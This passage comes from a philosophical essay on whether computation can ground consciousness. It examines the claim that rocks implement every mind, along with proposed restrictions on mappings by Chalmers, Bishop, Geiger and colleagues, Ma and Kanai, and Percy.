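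The other puzzle concerns duplicates. The man has a partner who repeats every calculation to check for mistakes. Whether there is one mind or two depends on whether we treat them as one system or two. The partner might repeat the calculations at night, after the man has left, or a thousand years later. One mind spread over a thousand years seems odd, but there is no obvious delay at which one mind becomes two. We might also divide the electrons in a computer into a thousand sets that all follow the same computation, and it is unclear whether that would give us a thousand minds.

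Under Platonism, there is one abstract run, and therefore one mind, however many people or machines carry it out. A troubling moral consequence is that if a computer simulates a person in pain, repeating the simulation a million times adds no suffering, and neither does running it once, because the abstract run exists anyway. Disagreeable Me accepts something close to this. He writes that a simulation is only a window onto another world, so someone who accidentally unplugs one with conscious inhabitants has not committed genocide.

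He doesn't think the same about shooting someone. The killer cuts the victim off from the people who love him and causes them grief. The killer is also responsible for where the victim's life story ends, although the story continues to exist, like a biography on a shelf. The first reason doesn't apply to a hermit whom nobody would miss. The second is weak because, as Disagreeable Me points out, there may be another mathematical object in which the victim lives on.

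### The Mathematical Universe Hypothesis

A Platonist can believe in a physical world as well as a mathematical one. Disagreeable Me goes further and accepts the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, our universe is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of elements with relations between them, and every other mathematical structure exists in the same sense. Tegmark argues that if the world is independent of human beings, a complete description of it should not depend on human concepts, and that such a description would contain only abstract elements and their relations.

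Disagreeable Me imagines an infinitely patient mathematician exploring the mathematical structure that exactly matches our universe. She would find every word we speak and every thought we have. He thinks the people in this structure would be conscious and would regard their surroundings as physical, even if she never looked. Since nothing would seem different to us if we were those people, he sees no need for a physical universe as well.

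He concludes that Bishop's pixies all exist, but in other universes. A pixie is located in its own world, not in ours, so breaking a rock doesn't affect it. The countless copies in different rocks are also a single mind, because the mappings all pick out the same abstract run. We could bring a pixie into our universe only by building a system that let us communicate with it, which would amount to building a supercomputer. No computationalist would find it absurd for a supercomputer to have a mind, and Disagreeable Me agrees with Smith on this point.

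Disagreeable Me accepts every mind in Bishop's conclusion and denies only that the minds are in the objects. This avoids the seemingly absurd result that rocks are conscious. But it also gives up the claim Bishop set out to refute, that implementing the right computation makes a thing conscious. According to Disagreeable Me, no physical object is conscious, not even a robot or a brain, and implementing a computation creates no mind. He still holds, as a practical rule, that we should treat a machine as conscious if it is as capable as we are, especially if its design follows the human brain.

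Smith objected that the pixie then seems to be in its rock in just the way that we are in our bodies, since we also continue to exist as mathematical objects if someone destroys our bodies. Disagreeable Me replied that our brains receive information from the world through our senses and act on the world through our bodies, and that destroying a person's body removes an intelligent being from the world, whereas destroying a rock removes only a rock.

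This difference is real, but it lies in what the brain and the rock do. If it determines which algorithm a brain runs, then there is a fact about implementation, and a computationalist can use it to exclude the rock without Platonism. Disagreeable Me holds instead that it is merely *useful* to describe my brain as running my mind. In that case only convenience connects me with this body rather than with a stone, so his reply doesn't fully answer Smith.

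Bishop suggested to Disagreeable Me that the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis is itself a kind of panpsychism. Disagreeable Me answered that panpsychists find consciousness throughout the physical world, whereas he finds it nowhere in it. He is right that "panpsychism" is the wrong word for his view. But Bishop had also complained that accepting the pixies would explain nothing, and this complaint still has some force. Disagreeable Me can ask which algorithms are conscious, but he can't explain why a conscious mind exists by pointing to anything that happened in a brain.

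A commenter named Jochen argued that the problem about rocks also arises in mathematics. Logicians can assign numbers to the symbols of a formal system so that calculations with the numbers correspond to steps of reasoning in the system. If they assign the numbers differently, the same calculations correspond to different reasoning. An abstract calculation is therefore as open to interpretation as a rock, and nothing in it determines which mind it is, if it is a mind at all.

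Disagreeable Me agreed that one abstract structure can represent many others, but he thinks that each of the others exists in its own right, so it doesn't matter which one the structure "really" represents. He had given Smith the example of the "HOPE" poster of Barack Obama. Nobody can prove that the poster doesn't show a different man who looks like Obama, but Obama is still a definite person.

The example assumes what Jochen questions. We know Obama independently of the poster, but all we know about an abstract run is how its states are related. We would still need to know why a run with a certain pattern is an experience of red and not of something else, or of nothing. Disagreeable Me says that the symbols in a mind get their meaning from their causal relations, but abstract objects don't cause anything. He would have to say that the symbols in an abstract run get their meaning from some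 mathematical relation between its states instead.

Jochen also asked what the abstract existence of a pixie contributes. He argued that without it, we could still run the same computation in our world, and the same puzzle about rocks would arise. Disagreeable Me answered that we can't coherently suppose that a possible algorithm doesn't exist, because by "exist" he only means that it is possible. He regards Platonism as a convention about how to use that word. But a convention can't make it true that an algorithm feels pain. His case therefore also depends on the claims that a mind is a mathematical structure and that our universe is one too, neither of which follows from the convention.

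In the discussion on SelfAwarePatterns, he argues that there is a reason to believe the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, because it explains why anything exists and why our universe is suitable for conscious life, without a creator or laws of physics that we simply have to accept. Minds in rocks offer no such benefit. But the explanation requires every other possible universe to exist as well, including those in which everything up to this moment is just as we remember it and then turns into noise.

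The problem of which experiences to expect therefore returns. The robot with the 100-pixel camera has an abstract run for every possible next picture, and nearly all of those pictures are noise. An ordinary computationalist can say that the robot should expect to go on seeing the room, because it is in a room and nothing is running the other continuations. A Platonist can't say this, because he thinks the other runs are equally real whether or not anything carries them out. He also can't appeal to the number of copies, since each run exists exactly once. He would need to give more weight to orderly runs for some mathematical reason, such as the length of the shortest program that produces them, and then explain why that length should determine what anyone will see next.

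## What computation still explains, and restricting the mappings instead

In the discussion on SelfAwarePatterns, Bishop wrote that if people accept the pixies, their theory "ceases to explain consciousness", because consciousness is everywhere. He thinks conceding that everything is conscious gets rid of the problem without explaining why or how it is. In a short review of another author's paper on artificial consciousness, he repeated that any computational account leads to a "vacuous form of panpsychism" (Bishop, 2023).

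### Why a patient is unconscious

A theory can explain a great deal about a feature that every object has. Every room has a temperature, but we can still explain that butter melts in the kitchen and not in the cellar because the kitchen is warmer. Bishop's complaint has force because every object would host the same complete set of minds, as if every room had every temperature at once. It would not be enough to show that consciousness is everywhere.

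Suppose a patient is awake at nine o'clock and under general anaesthetic at ten. An ordinary computationalist can say that her brain was running the computation for her experience at nine, and that the drug had stopped it by ten. But if the mapping premise is true, her brain and the operating table were both running that computation at both times, so the computation can't explain why she was awake only at nine.

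A believer in pixies can reply that the mind we find in the brain at ten under a far-fetched mapping isn't the patient's. She then has to say which mind is the patient's. The natural choice is the mind we find by reading the neurons the same way at nine and at ten, since its states control what the patient says and does. On this reading, the brain is no longer running the computation at ten. But the believer has now explained the difference between nine and ten by favouring one mapping, and someone who denies that there are any minds under the other mappings can give the same explanation.

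A computationalist who accepts minds in every rock can still hold that each computation comes with a particular experience, and that differences between computations explain why one experience is of red and another is of pain. But she can no longer explain where and when experiences occur. This is a serious loss, because researchers test theories of consciousness by comparing different brains, or the same brain at different times.

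### What usefulness supports

Smith defends computationalism because it is useful. He told Disagreeable Me that it gives neuroscience and psychology a framework in which their findings make sense, as natural selection does for biology. He would give it up for a theory that explained the findings at least as well. If a line of reasoning led from it to something absurd, he would sooner suspect a mistake in the reasoning than give up the theory.

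In his 2009 paper, Bishop acknowledges the huge value of computational models in psychology and neuroscience, and is willing to concede that they may one day simulate everything neurons do. He denies that the simulation would therefore have experiences, just as a program that simulates the properties of gold doesn't produce gold. Smith could answer that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated sum is a sum. That seems right for reasoning and memory, but the dispute is about whether it is also true of pain.

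Suppose a psychologist shows people a picture for a few hundredths of a second and asks whether they saw it, and a computational model correctly predicts how often they say yes. The model has predicted behaviour, in this case people's answers. To treat this success as evidence about experience, the psychologist has to assume that the answers, whether yes or no, are usually accurate reports of whether people experienced the picture. Most of us accept this, and if we do, the success of such models gives computationalism some support as a theory of experience.

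Someone who accepts the pixies can't rely on the assumption so freely, because in every trial, whatever the person says, her brain has an experience of the picture under some mapping. The believer can apply the assumption only to the mind that controls the person's speech, which again means favouring one mapping.

Smith qualified his appeal to usefulness. He said that computationalism is attractive because we can see logic circuits in neurons and synapses "without an overly elaborate interpretation". If this took as much interpretation as finding a mind in a rock, he thought, the theory would stop being useful and scientists would look for another. The successes he has in mind therefore support only a computationalism with fairly natural mappings, and anyone who relies on those successes has good reason to ask what they would lose by rejecting the mapping premise.

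### Chalmers's two conditions

Chalmers rejects the mapping premise by requiring an implementation to meet two conditions, which Mallah later built on. First, the object must get its counterfactuals right, meaning that it would also have responded correctly to other inputs or starting states. Second, it must have a separate part for each component of the computation's state. Bishop quotes Chalmers's reason for the first condition. A videotape of Chalmers's life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way. For the second condition, Chalmers describes computations as combinatorial state automata, which are abstract machines whose states have several components.

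A machine with three switches shows how much this demands. Each switch is up or down, so there are eight combinations. For each combination, the rules specify the next position of all three switches, which makes 24 requirements. A run of six moments has only five transitions, so it can test at most 15 of these requirements. With ten switches there are 10,240 requirements, and with a hundred there are about 10³². A computer can meet them all because its circuits apply the same few rules whatever positions the switches are in.

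Neither condition excludes much without the other. If we required separate parts but ignored counterfactuals, we could divide a rock into three regions and label each region's successive states. No region ever repeats a state, so Putnam's construction would work in each one. If we required correct counterfactuals but allowed one undivided state, Chalmers's clock with a dial would still qualify.

Together, the conditions are much harder to meet. Suppose that, under the rules, the first switch goes up next if the other two differ. If we changed the second region of the rock from a state labelled "down" to one labelled "up", the first region would have to respond exactly as the rule requires, but in a rock it would behave much as before.

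Defending the second condition to Bishop, Disagreeable Me agreed that every computer is a finite state automaton, but replied that every computer is also a lump of matter with a certain mass, and no computationalist thinks that having the right mass makes a lump conscious. Describing a computer's state as an undivided whole may similarly leave out what makes it a computer.

### Two robots and two compilers

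Bishop's reply concerns the condition about counterfactuals. He tries to show that responses a robot never makes cannot affect what it feels.

1. R1 is a robot that looks at a red square and would also have responded correctly to any other colour. Suppose that it experiences red.
2. We fix its input for a certain period. Many branches of its program will then never run.
3. We remove these branches one at a time. Wherever the program would have chosen between several next states, we make it go directly to the state that R1 would have entered anyway. The last robot in the series, R2, can go through only one sequence of states.
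4. If two physical systems engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same conscious experiences during it, if they have any.
5. If R1 and R2 had different experiences, then at some point in the series, removing a branch that was never going to run would have changed the experience. This would contradict 4.
6. So R2 has the same experience as R1.

Premise 4 is Maudlin's supervenience thesis. To support it, he imagines placing an inert object next to a system that is feeling a tickle. If the object doesn't interact with the system, it can hardly add to the tickle or take it away. Bishop thinks the same is true of an unused branch.

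Chalmers replies that the experience depends on the robot's whole functional organization. Removing one branch may make little difference, but R2 no longer has R1's organization, so nothing guarantees that it has the same experience. This amounts to denying premise 4.

Chrisley can keep premise 4. At a 2006 conference, he argued that the robots do not engage in the same activity. R1 tests its input before each choice and then goes to the next state, whereas R2 goes there without testing anything. Removing the branches also removes the tests, which are real physical events. Chrisley added that what a system would do in other circumstances depends on how it is physically built, so two robots that would act differently in those circumstances must differ physically somewhere.

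Bishop answers both of them with a robot in a simulated world, looking at a red square. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and some compilers also simplify a program if given information about its input in advance. Suppose one line of the robot's program means "if the square is red, store 1; otherwise, store 2". Compiler A replaces this line with "store 1", so Chrisley's objection applies. Compiler B keeps the test and deletes only the instruction to store 2. The robot still tests the colour and then stores 1, as before, but it can no longer respond correctly to a blue square.

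The robot from compiler B executes the same instructions as the original. If Maudlin's thesis is true, it has the same experience even though it lacks some of the original's counterfactuals. Chrisley could point out that the deleted instructions took up memory, so the two robots are not physically identical. But Maudlin's thesis concerns what a system does, and the deleted instructions did nothing.

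This is a good argument against requiring *every* counterfactual, but it doesn't extend to a rock. The robot from compiler B still performs every test, and its parts still affect one another as before, whereas a rock performs no such tests. Making the robot like a rock would require removing the tests too. That would change the robot's activity, so Maudlin's thesis would no longer apply. A computationalist could therefore grant that the robot from compiler B sees red and still deny that a rock does.

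Bishop also concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the argument does not work against a real robot, because no compiler can predict what input the robot will get from the real world. He thinks this does little to help computationalists, since the robot's experiences would then depend on its interactions with its surroundings as well as on its computations. That would be awkward for someone who thinks a simulated person in a simulated world could be conscious, but it would not imply that rocks have minds.

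Disagreeable Me raised two further objections on SelfAwarePatterns. The first, which he offered without endorsing, is that a robot with some of its branches removed might be conscious only during the steps that are still intact. Its experience would flicker without the robot noticing, just as a program doesn't detect being paused. The second is that if a compiler worked out everything the robot would do and replaced its program with a script, the robot would feel nothing, but any experience might have occurred during the compiling, because the compiler would have had to run the robot's computation to write the script. In milder cases, the experience might be divided between the compiling and the run, which he admitted was weird.

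Bishop said that he had never been "fully satisfied" with his published replies to Chalmers and Chrisley. He was working on a simpler reply, in which he would compare a robot that can respond to any input but receives fixed input with a counter that has a suitable mapping, and ask what the important difference is. According to Chalmers and Chrisley, the robot's parts respond to one another, unlike the counter's.

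### Every network and every algorithm

Chalmers's conditions require the causal structure of an object to match that of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this match precisely, using ideas from research on artificial neural networks. They represent the physical system and the computation as causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for how some variables depend on others. An intervention changes the model, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The system and the computation match if

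τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the model of the physical system, H is the computation, and i is an intervention on L. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates states of L into states of H. In words, intervening on the system, running it and then translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the computation and running that.

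Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. A simple circuit can do this in two stages. B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and the output C is "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

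A second circuit gives the same answers. D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and C copies D2. No single part of this circuit records whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so we can define B2 as "D1 and D2 agree". With this definition, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm. The interventions also correspond, but some are complicated. To change B1 without changing B2, we have to set D1 and also give D2 a new rule that depends only on the second pair.

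Requiring a separate part for each variable, as Chalmers does, would rule out such translations, but it would also exclude some systems that seem to be computing in a straightforward way. Geiger and colleagues describe a neural network that had learned the task. Researchers could not find B1 and B2 in any separate groups of its artificial neurons, but they did find them in weighted mixtures of many neurons. If brains also spread information across many cells, a strict rule about separate parts could imply that we don't run the computations that explain what we do.

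Allowing every translation has the opposite fault. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which implies that every neural network then implements every algorithm under certain conditions. The network must already give the right answers for the task, it must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers must lose practically no information. The translations exist but are extremely complicated, and the researchers failed to find them in experiments, even with flexible neural networks trained for the purpose.

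The theorem applies only to systems that give the right answers, so it doesn't imply that rocks have minds. It is closer to Putnam's narrower result about systems with the right inputs and outputs. But it is still a problem for computationalists who think experience depends on which algorithm a brain uses. If every translation counts, a brain uses every algorithm that would produce its behaviour, so it would have whatever experiences go with each of them.

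Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the network implements all these algorithms, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. If a child has learned the two-stage algorithm from shapes and faces, we can predict that she will also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, which we couldn't predict from a contrived translation. They conclude that the right restriction on translations may vary with the kind of system and what we want to explain. This is reasonable for psychology, but it can't settle which systems are conscious, since whether a child is in pain doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain.

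### Structure that belongs to the system

A computationalist therefore needs a restriction that doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. Ma and Kanai (2026) try to provide one in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, partly in response to an argument Lerchner published earlier that year. Lerchner argued that physics contains no symbols until a conscious "mapmaker" divides continuous physical changes into a fixed alphabet. The same record of a changing voltage can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. Lerchner concluded that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it, an argument that applies to laptops as much as to rocks.

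Ma and Kanai agree that labels depend on an observer, but they distinguish labelling from two other things a scientist does. One is choosing the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. The other is finding the level of detail that best shows the system's causal structure, for instance the level at which we learn most from an intervention about what the system will do next. They argue that a label can't be wrong about the system, because changing it changes no prediction. But an experiment can show that a choice of variables is wrong, for example if the choice implies that disturbing one part of a brain will affect another and it doesn't.

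They propose two conditions on any computational property that could matter to consciousness. It must not depend on labels, just as the angles of a triangle do not depend on how we draw the axes. It must also involve parts that constrain one another, so that disturbing one affects the others. A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets the first condition but fails the second, because it has only one relevant variable. A recording of a brain's activity also fails the second, because changing one moment of the recording doesn't change later moments as it would in the brain. Putnam's rock fails for the same reason.

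This is a good answer to Lerchner's claim that all such choices are equally arbitrary. But even when a choice could have turned out wrong, other choices may also be right. For example, two ways of drawing a brain's boundary might both correctly predict what happens when we stimulate it. Ma and Kanai accept that their account applies only once someone has made these choices, and that different measures can favour different levels of detail in the same system. They also say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so a computationalist still needs a theory of which structures are conscious.

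In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) show how much depends on the choice of interventions. They discuss their earlier proposal to count two states of a system as the same if no sequence of future inputs could lead to different outputs. This test doesn't require labeling the states. But it treats a brain and a giant lookup table as equivalent if they always give the same outputs, and it can't distinguish the two circuits for comparing pictures either.

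They therefore add interventions on the internal parts, and require the distinctions between a computation's states to affect what the system does. Reversing B1 in the first circuit reverses the answer, but reversing D1 in the second changes nothing, because C copies D2. The circuits run different algorithms by this test. But they match again if we may also replace several rules at once, as translating between the circuits requires. Kanai and Ma leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which interventions matter.

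### Keeping the conditions modest

A computationalist who adds conditions to exclude rocks may find it hard to explain why she doesn't add more. In 2024, Shiller proposed stricter conditions, under which the parts of a conscious system must relate fairly directly to its physical components, act through their own causal powers, and persist over time. Shiller imagined a massive brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns, together with a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting them. Under these rules, the brain's activity exactly mirrors that of a human brain, but it seems strange to call it conscious. Shiller's conditions exclude both this brain and conventional digital computers.

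Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, agree that implementation needs some conditions. They call a condition "substantive" if it denies consciousness to systems that an influential computational theory would otherwise count as conscious, and "lightweight" if it does not. Lightweight conditions typically just block the trivial mappings. Dung and Kersten object that if Shiller's conditions apply to implementation in general, then ordinary laptops don't implement computations, a result no plausible account can have. They prefer the mechanistic account of computation, on which a part counts as computational because of what it contributes to an organized mechanism, regardless of how anyone labels it.

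If the proposed restrictions on mappings are right, a computationalist can exclude rocks without excluding conscious machines. But philosophers test accounts of computation partly by checking that they classify laptops, and not things like stomachs, as computers. We have no similar list of things that feel, beyond ourselves and some animals, so an account that passes this test could still be wrong about which things are conscious.

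### What restriction costs and what acceptance costs

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, asks which choices remain arbitrary even if we ignore contrived mappings like the one for Searle's wall. One example is a circuit with two inputs and two outputs, each either 0 or 1. If we look only at the first output, the circuit computes "exclusive or". If we look only at the second, it computes AND. If we look at both, it adds two one-digit binary numbers. Nothing in the circuit makes one of these the correct reading. With 20 outputs, there are over a million ways to choose which to look at. Similarly, we could include a particular brain cell in the computation or leave it out, and we might identify a slightly different mind in each case.

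Percy argues that this puts computationalists in a trilemma. They usually claim three advantages for their theory:

- Causal relevance: the conscious computation helps to determine what the system does.
- Substrate neutrality: any material will do, as long as it has the right causal structure.
- Assignment discrimination: only a modest share of physical things are conscious, and the theory identifies them.

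According to Percy, every version of the theory examined so far has to weaken at least one of these. But Percy doesn't think general arguments can settle the matter. A billion grains of sand can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but each grain can fall to the ground only once, so the sand can't carry out long chains of causes. If consciousness requires a very intricate mechanism, such mechanisms may be rare even in a world full of complicated objects. Researchers would have to identify the mechanism and then find out how common it is.

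A computationalist who restricts the mappings gives up a little of these advantages. If she requires a separate place for every variable, she excludes systems that spread their information out and so loses some substrate neutrality. If she allows every natural way of drawing a boundary, she may have to accept many overlapping minds in each head, though they would be nearly alike and all lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. If she requires every counterfactual, she has to reject Maudlin's thesis and let idle parts of a machine affect what it feels. There is also no agreed account of which variables and interventions count.

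A computationalist who accepts the pixies keeps substrate neutrality in full and can keep Maudlin's thesis. But she gives up assignment discrimination completely, and she gives up causal relevance for nearly every mind she believes in, since a pixie's experience has no effect on the rock. She also still has to restrict the mappings. To explain why an anaesthetised patient is unconscious, she has to say which mapping picks out the patient's own mind, and why that one. Her rival has to answer the same question.
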